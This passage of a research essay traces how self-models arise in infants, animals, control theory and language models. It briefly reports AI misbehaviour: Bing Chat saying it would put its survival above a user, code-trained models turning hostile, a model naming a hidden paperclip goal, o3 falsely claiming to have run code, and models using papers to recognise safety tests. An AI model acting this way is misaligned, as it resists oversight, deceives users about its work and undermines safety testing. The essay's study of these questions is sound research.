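These schemes organise findings and do not prove anything by themselves, but children do acquire the parts at different ages. Five-month-olds detect contingency. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* cites studies in which infants of four to nine months preferred looking at another infant's face to their own, so they may already know something about their own appearance. Children pass the mark test about a year later. Using a delayed video to find a sticker on their heads is harder still, and *Investigating self-recognition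 in bonobos* reports that two-year-olds had more trouble with this than three-year-olds. In *Intermodal origins of self-perception*, Bahrick suggests that knowledge of one's movements and knowledge of one's appearance may develop separately because they rest on different information.

Some animals seem to detect the contingency between their own movements and an image without recognising themselves, so detecting contingency is not enough for self-recognition. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* describes capuchin monkeys that clearly distinguished live video of themselves from video delayed by one second, but showed no explicit sign of recognising themselves. *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image* reports that three chimpanzees, by contrast, removed stickers from their heads even when the video was delayed by one to four seconds. Capuchins and five-month-old infants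 still lack something that two-year-olds have.

### Experiments that change the experience

One skill infants may need is locating a touch on their own body. They get better at reaching for a touched spot over their first year, and UT Austin's *Self Recognition and Tactile Guidance* links this skill to recognising themselves in mirrors. In 2024 Lisa Chinn, Jeffrey Lockman and two colleagues tried to speed up this recognition. They stuck small vibrating discs to toddlers' foreheads and cheeks, starting at about 14 months, according to UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch*. The toddlers reached for the discs, then did so again facing a mirror. A control group had the mirror but no discs. The researchers followed both groups monthly until the children passed a mark test or turned 21 months.

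The children who touched their faces more recognised themselves about two months earlier than is usual. This is some of the most direct evidence that bodily experience helps, but children differ in how readily they reach for a buzzing disc, and the ones who touched more may have been developing faster anyway. The training also rehearsed much of the test, since in both a child reaches for a spot on its face in front of a mirror. But a child could also pass by saying "me" or its own name, which the discs gave no practice in.

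Mirrors alone do little to help monkeys recognise themselves. According to Anderson and Gallup, researchers have given monkeys mirrors from birth, for months or years, at various angles and together with other members of their group, and have found no compelling evidence of self-recognition. Throughout that time, the reflections moved almost exactly as the monkeys did. In 2015, Liangtang Chang and colleagues in Shanghai added a sensation. They shone a mildly irritating laser on monkeys' faces in front of a mirror and rewarded the monkeys with food for touching the spot. After 12 to 38 days, the monkeys touched up to 95% of the spots, and they went on to touch dye and light that they could not feel. The Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Can Learn to See Themselves in the Mirror* (2015) reports that five of the seven monkeys also used the mirror, unprompted, to inspect body parts they normally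 could not see.

One objection is that Chang and colleagues had trained the monkeys to give the right answer. In the early 1980s, other researchers had trained pigeons to peck at marks on their own bodies, and Gallup and colleagues compare that training to coaching people on the answers to an IQ test. They argue that an animal that really recognised itself would also use the mirror to explore its body, and the pigeons did not.

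Chang's group answered with a different training method in 2017. *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (Institute of Neuroscience, 2017) describes how three monkeys learned to touch a light spot on a board beside them, seeing the spot only in a mirror. No spot fell on their bodies during training, but when one appeared on their faces, all three touched it. They later passed the standard test in their home cages. *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017) reports that the training took two to four weeks.

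A monkey could still pass by following the rule "touch the spot in the mirror", which doesn't refer to a self. The monkeys' unrewarded inspection of their own bodies is harder to explain this way and meets the criterion that the pigeons failed, but it isn't decisive. Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware* reports a dispute over whether monkeys that look at their genitals in a mirror are showing self-awareness. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) also reports self-directed behaviour in monkeys with surgical implants on their heads, so this kind of training may not be the only way to produce it.

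*Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* comes closest to removing the conditioning problem, though it studied only one animal. An experimenter trained a macaque for two weeks by touching her and moving her limbs while she watched in a mirror, which paired what she felt with what she saw. She received no reward for touching herself, yet afterwards she reached for laser spots on her body that she could see only in the mirror.

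If these results hold up, the macaques failed earlier less because they lacked information than because they had no reason to use it. A monkey can live beside a mirror for years with nothing to gain from locating its own hand in the reflection, whereas in the 2017 training it got food only if it located its hand.

Cleaner fish, which are small reef fish, seem to need much less. They attack their reflections at first, then stop. After researchers mark a fish's throat, the fish scrapes it on the bottom of the tank if it has seen the mark in a mirror, but not if it has seen the mark on another fish. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* concedes that each of its new experiments probably has another explanation, but argues that together they are harder to dismiss. The researchers injected the mark instead of painting it on. This might have irritated the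 throat, but irritation alone would not explain why the fish had to see the mark before they scraped.

*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023) reports that fish that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves as often as photographs of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked pictures of their own face less, even on a stranger's body, but kept attacking a stranger's face on their own body. This suggests they had learned what their face looks like. The drop in aggression does not show that they knew the face was their own, since a fish may also stop attacking a face because it has become familiar.

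How quickly a fish recognises itself is not enough to show whether it was already self-aware or learned by association. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025) argues that fish which recognise themselves quickly must have been self-aware already, because learning by association would be slow. But learning by association can be very fast. For example, a rat may avoid a food for good after one bout of illness.

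### Bodily feedback and other people

Some psychologists think that self-recognition depends on other people at least as much as on the body. Their most dramatic evidence is a 1971 study, described by Anderson and Gallup, in which laboratory-born chimpanzees raised in isolation showed no sign of recognising themselves, while wild-born chimpanzees from groups did. The isolated animals could see their hands move and feel themselves touch their faces, so bodily signals were evidently not enough for them. But isolation damages much more than a young ape's sense of self, and it could have left them too frightened or passive to explore a mirror.

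Comparisons between human cultures involve less extreme differences. *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* reports that children recognise themselves earlier in places such as Greece, where parents spend more time face to face with infants and hand them objects more often, than in places such as Cameroon, where parents emphasise body contact. Costa Rican children, whose parents do both, fall in between. Being carried or stroked by somebody else is not double touch and doesn't depend on what the infant does, so these results need not contradict a theory based on touch, even though the infants with the most body contact recognise themselves last.

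Culture also affects how children respond to the test. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites work by Broesch and colleagues in which only two of 82 Kenyan children passed. The other 80 may have had little experience with mirrors, or may not have thought it their place to touch a mark that an adult had put there, so their failure does not show that they had no idea who they were. A study by Kärtner and colleagues in four cultural settings found that differences in self-recognition were largely associated with how much caretakers valued a child's individuality and autonomy. Those values could affect either a child's self-knowledge or its willingness to act in front of a stranger.

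The more specific social evidence also involves contingency. *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory Information in 5‐Month‐Olds* cites findings that children are more likely to recognise themselves if their mothers respond promptly and imitate them. Infants whose mothers respond more often also look longer at live video of their own legs than at delayed video. A parent who copies an infant's expressions is rather like an imperfect mirror, so other people may help partly by making more events follow from the infant's own actions.

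Bodily contingency has better support than social scaffolding, because researchers have manipulated it directly and got results within weeks. Most of the social evidence is correlational, and the isolation study removed too much at once. If cleaner fish really recognise themselves, they are slight evidence that social scaffolding isn't necessary, since they grow up without parental care. A good experiment would assign some infants to touch practice, some to extra imitation by their parents, some to both and some to neither. If imitation helped infants who already had plenty of touch practice, other people would be contributing something that bodily contingency alone does not.

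### What carries over to artificial learners

Any learner that acts and then observes the result can use contingency. For each sensor reading x_{t+1}, it can compare how well it predicts the reading from past readings with and without its action a_t. If including a_t improves the prediction a lot, the learner can classify x as part of its body or as something it controls. A robot that learns a forward model already has the data for this comparison.

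During pretraining, a language model's predictions never change the text it receives, so it is like an infant that only ever sees recordings of other people's legs. Once the model generates text, each word it picks comes back as input, so the contingency between its output and that input is perfect. This doesn't settle whether any stage of training encourages the model to use that contingency, for instance to recognise its own writing.

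The benefit of linking two channels is harder to transfer to language models. Felt and seen movement are separate measurements of one event, and so are the two sensations in a double touch. A language model has a single stream of tokens. Its closest equivalent to a second channel is its internal activity, since it could compare the word that appears with the probabilities it had just computed. But a word with high probability may be one the model produced or one that anyone would have written, so the comparison identifies the source less reliably than double touch does.

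The order and timing of human development should not carry over to neural networks at all. Infants begin with reflexes, an interest in faces and a nervous system that evolved to control a body, whereas a network usually begins with random weights. *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self* mentions a proposal by Rochat that a built-in sense of bodily unity could help artificial systems learn as quickly as children do. The infant studies do not test this proposal, and a designer who followed it would be supplying the self-model before training.

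The macaques are probably the most useful comparison. For an artificial learner, too, having information about itself may matter less than being rewarded in training for using it.

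## The view that the training objective decides

The second view of where self-models come from generalises the case of the macaques, which learned to use mirrors once food depended on it. It holds that the training objective, meaning the loss or reward that training tries to improve, determines whether a system models itself, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. A system comes to model itself when its output affects its later loss or reward and it can't do as well without information about itself. A program that writes text can meet both conditions, but a robot arm that repeats one movement forever meets only the first, because it can do just as well by following a fixed routine.

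### What the theorems prove

Several theorems about good agents concern models of the environment rather than of the agent itself. They seem to support this view because people often summarise them simply as proofs that a good agent must contain a model.

The oldest is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event and the response together determine an outcome Z. They counted regulation as successful when Z has the lowest possible entropy. The entropy of Z in bits is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over its possible values z. It is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit.

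To prove this, suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without increasing the entropy. So the simplest optimal regulator is a function from system states to responses, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

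That is a weak sense of "model". A function may give the same response to every state, so a regulator that ignores the system can count as a model of it. Low entropy also needn't mean success in the ordinary sense, since the outcome is perfectly predictable if a heating system lets the pipes freeze every winter. The proof covers how the response depends on the state of the system, but not how a regulator with partial evidence would infer that state. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well without being models, although these will be more complex than necessary.

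*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gets a result about all good regulators by changing what "model" means. The agent has an internal state x, takes an action, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new state. It is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combinations of agent and environment states that the agent and environment never leave once inside. An observer can then interpret x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in this set. Because the agent and environment never leave the set, the belief attributed to the agent at the next step always includes every environment state that a careful reasoner would still consider possible.

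Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but so does a doorstop, whose "belief" never changes because it has only one internal state. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. By Yetman's standard, such a model is not a representation, because something with a single state has zero entropy and cannot carry information.

Their theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its temperature steady. Even here, where a self-model might seem most likely, the beliefs that the theorem attributes to the animal are about its environment.

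Control engineers have a stronger result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates it using only sets and functions. Under Wonham's assumptions, a controller that perfectly tracks an external signal must contain a faithful copy of the dynamics that produce the signal. Wonham assumes that the whole system settles into perfect tracking from any starting point, that the state of the external signal could be worked out from the controller's states over time, and that the controller receives a correction only when there is an error. While tracking is perfect, the controller gets no corrections, so its next state depends only on its present one. For example, a telescope that follows a star without error can stay on the star only if something inside it turns at the same rate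 as the sky.

*The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language account of the proof, describes these assumptions as "pretty strong". It also suggests treating any two states of the world as one if the difference between them never affects the controller. On that reading, the controller models only the differences that affect it. This limit is sensible, but it makes the conclusion less surprising. Trained networks don't track anything perfectly, and the controller in any case copies what Wonham calls the "outside world".

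The result closest to modern AI, from 2025, concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of several steps, in an environment whose state they can fully observe. Jonathan Richens and three colleagues showed how to recover a model of the environment from such an agent's choices. Their method offers the agent a choice between two goals, for example that an action should succeed at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the action's success rate. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent and its goals become longer. No such guarantee exists for an agent that only cares about the next step.

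This model describes how the environment responds to actions and contains nothing about the agent's own goals or reliability. Someone can extract it from the agent's behaviour without learning how the network stores it.

All these results assume a division between agent and environment, then conclude that the agent has a model of the environment. They imply a self-model only if facts about the agent are also facts about its environment. This happens when an engineer counts a robot's legs as part of what its controller regulates, or when an agent deals with people whose behaviour depends on what sort of agent it is. But the theorems don't establish when training leads a network to learn such facts.

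### What it is worth to know who wrote the text

In a toy case, we can calculate exactly how much a predictor gains from knowing a fact about itself. Suppose a network reads a stream of symbols, each of which is A or B. In stretches the network wrote, 90% of the symbols are A, compared with 50% in stretches by other writers. One bit, called the source, records whether the network wrote the current stretch.

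The lowest loss that the network can achieve is the entropy of the next symbol given what it knows. For a symbol that is A with probability p, this is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). If half of the text is the network's own and it cannot tell which half, then p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the loss is H(0.7) = 0.881 bits per symbol. If it knows the source, its loss is H(0.9) = 0.469 on its own text and 1 on everyone else's, an average of 0.734. So knowing the source saves 0.147 bits per symbol. The saving depends heavily on the mixture:

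| Share of text that is the network's own | Loss without the source (bits) | Loss with the source (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| 90% | 0.584 | 0.522 | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

Plain pretraining corresponds to the top row, so a network would not reduce its loss by distinguishing its own text from other people's. In the bottom row, all the text is the network's own, so the source never varies and knowing it doesn't help. The network benefits from telling the two apart only when training mixes them. At 1% the benefit is small, but a network could still learn the distinction, since large networks also learn rare facts that reduce their average loss by very little.

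If a role marker at the start of each stretch of text already identifies the source, representing authorship separately does not lower the training loss, whatever the mix of sources in the training data. This is consistent with the signal that Li and colleagues found inside chat models, which tracks the role given in the template rather than the actual author. To make a network represent authorship separately from the role marker, one would have to train it on conversations in which the marker is sometimes wrong.

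A network also does not necessarily need self-knowledge to work out the source of a text. It can recognise a style that uses the letter A often without knowing that the style is its own. Suppose the network wrote half the text, and nine of the first ten symbols in a stretch are A. The odds are then about 40 to 1 that the network wrote that stretch, and any other reader who knew the two styles would reach the same conclusion.

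Recognition based on the network's own current tendencies stays accurate when training changes the network's habits, but a stored description of the author goes out of date. On-policy training creates this situation because the text keeps changing along with the network. Off-policy training also produces some self-recognition in language models, which is therefore a problem for the objective view.

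### Why a predictor should not learn from its own actions

When a network confuses its own outputs with other people's, the harm can go beyond a slightly higher loss. In 2021 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described a mistake that sequence predictors make when they start to act.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. A predictor trains on recordings of experts who know where the prize is and open the correct door 90% of the time. It learns, correctly, that an opened door has the prize behind it 90% of the time. The predictor then has to choose a door itself without knowing where the prize is. It picks the left door at random, reads its choice back as part of the record, and predicts a prize with 90% confidence. The true chance is 50%, so this overconfidence adds an average of 0.74 bits per attempt to its log loss, compared with predicting 50%.

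Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. In the notation of causal inference, the predictor uses P(prize | a) when it should use P(prize | do(a)). The expression do(a) means that something other than the usual causes set the action, so the choice of door is not evidence about the prize, although whatever the predictor sees after opening the door still is.

This is one of the clearest theoretical reasons for a text predictor to represent at least one fact about itself, namely which past actions were its own. But whether it needs to do so depends on the training data. In recordings of experts, every action is an expert's, so treating actions as evidence is correct, and a predictor that didn't would have a higher loss. If the system takes every action itself during training, treating actions as evidence is always a mistake, and the network can stop making that inference without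 representing whose actions they were. It has to represent who acted only if it encounters both kinds of action in training and needs to handle them differently.

One solution, then, is to let the predictor act during training and correct it in the situations its actions lead to. Pretraining on a fixed body of text can't do this, and neither can fine-tuning on example conversations if somebody else wrote all the answers.

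### Agents that predict their own future

In the cases so far, the network has only needed to represent its past. Representing its future behavior is useful when the value of one choice depends on how well the network will carry out the next one.

Suppose a network earns 1 point for a correct answer. It can answer from memory, which is right with probability c, or use a calculator, which is always right but loses it 0.2 points. It should use the calculator whenever c is below 0.8. If c is the same for every question, training can instil the better habit without the network having to represent c. If c varies from question to question, a network that can estimate it will score higher than one with a fixed habit. That estimate is self-knowledge only if it reflects what this particular network gets wrong, and an estimate based on which questions are hard for everyone might be enough to get the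 higher score.

Elliot Catt and colleagues developed a much more general theory of self-prediction in 2023. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans by searching through possible sequences of future actions. Their own agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its future actions instead of searching through them. It learns these predictions from its past behaviour, estimates how well each available action would turn out if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the best estimate. It also learns from each choice it makes, so its predictions and behaviour can improve together. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI.

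This shows that self-prediction can replace a great deal of planning, but not that an agent needs it. AIXI does just as well by working out its future actions from scratch each time. The case for self-prediction in real agents therefore has to rest on how much computation that search takes, which this result doesn't address. The theory also doesn't explain where a self-predictor would come from, since Catt and colleagues built one into their agent, much as Lipson built one into his robots.

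Self-prediction may be harder to avoid when an agent deals with other agents. If the others are trying to predict the agent, its forecast of their actions has to include what they expect it to do. In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues described agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe, and so treat themselves as part of the world they are uncertain about. When two of these agents run similar algorithms, each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

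The prisoner's dilemma shows why this could matter. Two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that expects the other to match its choice with probability p can expect 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it does better by cooperating when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will always defect.

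Here an agent gains by treating its own action as evidence, which is what Ortega and colleagues warn against. The two cases differ because a random choice of door is unrelated to where the prize is, whereas the choices of two similar programs have a common cause. To tell them apart, an agent would need to know a lot about itself, including how closely its way of deciding resembles the other program's. This is a better argument for a rich self-model than any of the theorems about regulation provides, but it applies only to agents that train among others like them.

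*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* applies similar reasoning to language models. It argues that their outputs are actions, because the consequences come back to the model and close a control loop. It also argues that intelligent systems are pushed towards metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking, by the need to model others who are modelling them. This is plausible as a description of a model in use. But training can produce self-prediction only if the consequences of the model's outputs come back to it during training, which doesn't happen in pretraining.

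### Making self-prediction part of the task

Researchers can also put self-prediction into the objective directly and see what changes. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* did this with the loss

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (â_i − a_i)²

where L_c is the classification error, a_i is the activity of one of n chosen units, and â_i is the network's own prediction of that activity. The researchers varied the weight w_s on self-prediction and trained each version ten times, on handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews.

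They then removed the self-prediction outputs, so that all the networks had the same structure, and measured complexity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, where a narrower spread means more weights are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. Both measures fell on all three tasks.

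The threshold also fell further as the researchers put more weight on self-prediction, except in the smallest digit networks, which failed to learn the digits properly at the highest settings. The spread of the networks' weights followed the same pattern for film reviews and mostly for digits, but not for photographs. Apart from the failed digit networks, accuracy was roughly unchanged, with a slight improvement on film reviews. One reason for caution is that the threshold is hard to estimate, and the researchers chose the settings for the estimate partly by judging the shape of the loss curves.

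The results are real, but they could mean only that the extra loss rewards simplicity, because a network can also lower its self-prediction error by becoming easier to predict. A unit whose activity never changes is perfectly predictable, yet a network made only of such units would contain no information about itself or anything else. The researchers don't dispute this mechanism, and propose that part of learning to model oneself is making oneself easier to model. That may be a useful form of regularisation (methods that keep a network from becoming needlessly complex), but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

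In the digit networks, the layer that predicted activations received those same activations as input, so it could have succeeded by copying them. It moved towards copying them but never did so exactly. More importantly, no later part of the network received the predictions, and the classifier still worked after the researchers removed them, so the predictions don't meet Yetman's standard for a representation.

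Two controls would make the experiment more informative. In the first, the self-prediction error would adjust only the predictions, not the activity being predicted, so the network could not reduce the error by simplifying itself. In the second, each network would predict the activity of a different network. If complexity fell just as much, the effect would not be specific to self-prediction.

Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist who worked on these experiments, proposes that brains need a self-model to help control their attention. This model, which he calls an attention schema, is a simplified account of what the brain's attention is doing. In 2021 he and Andrew Wilterson tested the idea on an artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning to follow a moving target with a spotlight of attention. The agent learned the task with an attention schema but did worse without one, although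 its other inputs contained enough information to learn the task in principle.

Unlike the classifiers, this agent used the information about itself, but the result only partly supports the view that the training objective decides. The agent's reward depended on controlling its attention, and the information was available, yet the agent didn't make good use of it until the designers provided a schema. A larger network or longer training might have removed the need for one, but the experiment suggests that an objective can make a self-model useful without making it easy to learn.

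Attention schemas seem to help more when agents have to cooperate. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* reports that earlier work found modest gains for single agents and large gains for groups. This is roughly what Meulemans's theory would predict, but some of the improvement could come from information about the other agents rather than from the self-model. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues explain that agents in such studies received a direct visual signal of other agents' attention as well as their own.

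Normandale and colleagues overstate the results of the classifier experiments when they also cite them as showing that networks with an attention schema predict others better and become more predictable to them. Each of those networks classified pictures or text on its own, and the experimenters proposed the social benefits without testing them.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* uses a method called self-interventional learning to predict the effects of disabling a system's own parts. This method deals better with the problem of simplicity, because the system being modelled in the main experiments was a fixed circuit of 24 parts and could not make itself easier to predict. Some parts were backups for each other, so disabling one had little effect but disabling both had a large effect. Other parts came in pairs that contributed only when both were working.

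The learned self-model was always given the results of disabling each part separately. When the number of pairs for which it was also given results rose from 4 to 56, its average error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015. In another test, shuffling the results among the pairs raised the error from 0.014 to 0.074, so the model had learned about particular parts, not just the typical size of an effect. It correctly predicted the direction of the interaction for 58 of 60 pairs of parts that backed each other up, but for only 18% of the pairs whose members needed each other.

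A much simpler method was to add up the effects of disabling each part separately. This predicted most pairs better than the learned model did, because most parts did not interact. The two methods also had different strengths when the system had to choose which pair to switch off with the least damage. The table gives the average shortfall from the best choice, on a scale where 0 is the best option and 1 the worst:

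| Kind of choice | Learned self-model | Adding separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Involving backups | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Involving parts that need each other | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The self-model helped when the simpler method failed but made results worse when that method was enough. This agrees with the second condition of the objective view, that a system must be unable to do as well without the information. Results on image classifiers were also mixed. On pictures of clothing, using learned predictions to choose repairs led to accuracy after damage 0.55 percentage points higher than choosing among repairs the system had actually tried. On a harder set of photographs, the difference was 0.03 points over 82 runs, indistinguishable from zero.

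As with the robots, though, a designer decided to add a self-model. In the main experiments, the self-model was a standard regression program that learned about the circuit from outside. The results therefore show what such a model can learn and when it helps, but not whether ordinary training would produce one.

The toy example suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train identical networks to predict text in which 0%, 1%, 50% or 100% comes from the network itself, some with reliable role tags and some without. They could then look for an internal representation of authorship and edit it to see whether the network uses it. If the training objective determines whether networks represent themselves, this representation should be strongest near 50% and absent at 0% and 100%. It should also track the tag rather than the actual author in networks trained with reliable tags.

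## The view that language models learn who they are from text

In plain pretraining, a network does no better by distinguishing its own text from other text. Yet chatbots can usually say that they are language models, name the company that made them and explain roughly how they work. According to the third view of where self-models come from, they learned this from text, as they learned other facts. Pretraining data contain a great deal about AI systems. The network then learns from a prompt or later training that it is an AI, and applies what it has learned about AI systems to itself.

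On this view, a language model learns about itself from facts that people have written down, and needs neither a body nor an objective that rewards self-knowledge. It should therefore know more about AI systems in general than about itself. Blandfort and Pawar's results roughly fit this prediction, since models' answers about themselves matched their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general did.

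### Characters in a text

The view grew out of the observation that a base model can continue a sermon, a court transcript or a quarrel between two lovers without being any of the people who speak. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus built a general account on this and called such models simulators. Janus compared a simulator to the laws of physics and its characters to objects that obey those laws. A character's goals are not the simulator's, and the same simulator can produce another character with the opposite goals. The word "simulator" describes what happens when a model generates text step by step, but it doesn't establish that the network works by building a miniature person inside itself.

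Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this account to chatbots that say "I". They illustrate it with a guessing game in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. This happens because it never chose an object, although a chatbot with hidden notes could choose one and write it down. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is unsettled in the same way and becomes more definite as the conversation goes on.

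On this view, the character a model plays also draws its idea of what it is from text. Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. It is unclear whether that meant saving the servers, that single conversation or something else. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the character's answer to this question will draw on the prompt, the conversation so far and technical writing about language models in the training data. Hao and Ho's later experiment fits this argument, because training on plain statements changed what some models accepted as themselves. However, Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models and leave open how well role-play describes a model after reinforcement learning.

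Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to finished assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example gives the network evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the example contains the response y to a prompt x, then

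P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being helpful and a 1% probability to it being malicious. Suppose also that a helpful character would slip a security flaw into requested code 0.1% of the time, and a malicious one 20% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 67%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have written it, so the example would hardly change the probabilities.

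Experiments show the same pattern. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, but not when the training prompts had asked for insecure code. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of the idea is somewhat too strong.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from things assistants say about themselves that cannot be true. One Claude model, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors". OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The idea of wearing a blazer could not have come from the network's internal states, but it is common in human writing.

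Text about AI also influences what models say about themselves. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave paperclips as the goal, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The opening words forced it to name some goal, so its answer isn't evidence that it had one. But post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the example probably came from pretraining text.

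The networks' internal activity also provides evidence for this view. Researchers cited by Marks and colleagues found a direction in the activity of models trained as assistants that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may detect representations that survive from pretraining more easily than ones that post-training creates.

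Proponents of this view report a result that is hard to explain if a finished assistant only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to toss a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually gave each about 50%. Preferences from post-training had therefore affected the user's words, not just the Assistant's. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

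If Marks and colleagues are right, a network's self-reports describe the character it is playing and may not be true of the network itself. They imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be sincere in saying "I don't know", even though the network would still contain the results.

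The account may also become less accurate as training uses more RL. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned to play Go by RL alone, without human text to supply a character. They saw no sign during 2025 that their account was becoming less accurate about how assistants behave, but they think it could. In an online discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter describes a rival account in which a large amount of RL distorts the existing character rather than switching to a new one.

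### How a description becomes behaviour

To use what it has learned about itself from text, a model must act on facts that the current prompt doesn't mention. For example, it may have learned from a research paper how a safety test works, but the test won't quote the paper. Using facts from training in this way is called out-of-context reasoning, and *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) provided the standard demonstration.

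They were interested in it as a component of situational awareness, and they use an example to explain what else situational awareness requires. The actor Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know exactly how developers test language models and never apply this knowledge to its own situation.

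Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of any country. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots, with no examples of their replies. They then asked each model to reply as one of the chatbots, using prompts that didn't mention its habit.

Training GPT-3 on up to 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot failed at first to make it behave as described. It behaved that way at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without this training, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the automatic grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, the score rose to 17%. That is still low, since a model that performed one of the seven tasks perfectly and failed the other six would score 14%.

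Larger models also did better in both model families that they tested. Even the smallest models could recite the descriptions when asked about a chatbot in a new way, so they mostly lacked the ability to act on them. Combining two documents was harder still. When one document said that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent, the best model scored 9%.

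Berglund and colleagues do not know why paraphrases help, but they report that learning "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville" does not make a model more likely to produce Smith's name when a sentence begins with "The mayor of Icardsville". A single wording may therefore teach a fact in only one direction, and paraphrases may help by stating it in others. If so, a language model should most easily learn what many people have written about AI in many different ways. A peculiarity that one document mentions once would be much harder to learn.

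The descriptions don't all have to be true, either. In another experiment, two fictional news sources disagreed about what each of 60 chatbots did, and for 40 of them the training data also showed which source was right. When one source had been right 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that source's claim for 92% of the remaining chatbots. This matters for the text view because the internet contains many false claims about AI. But the models only had to repeat the right description, and early attempts to make them act on it were inconclusive.

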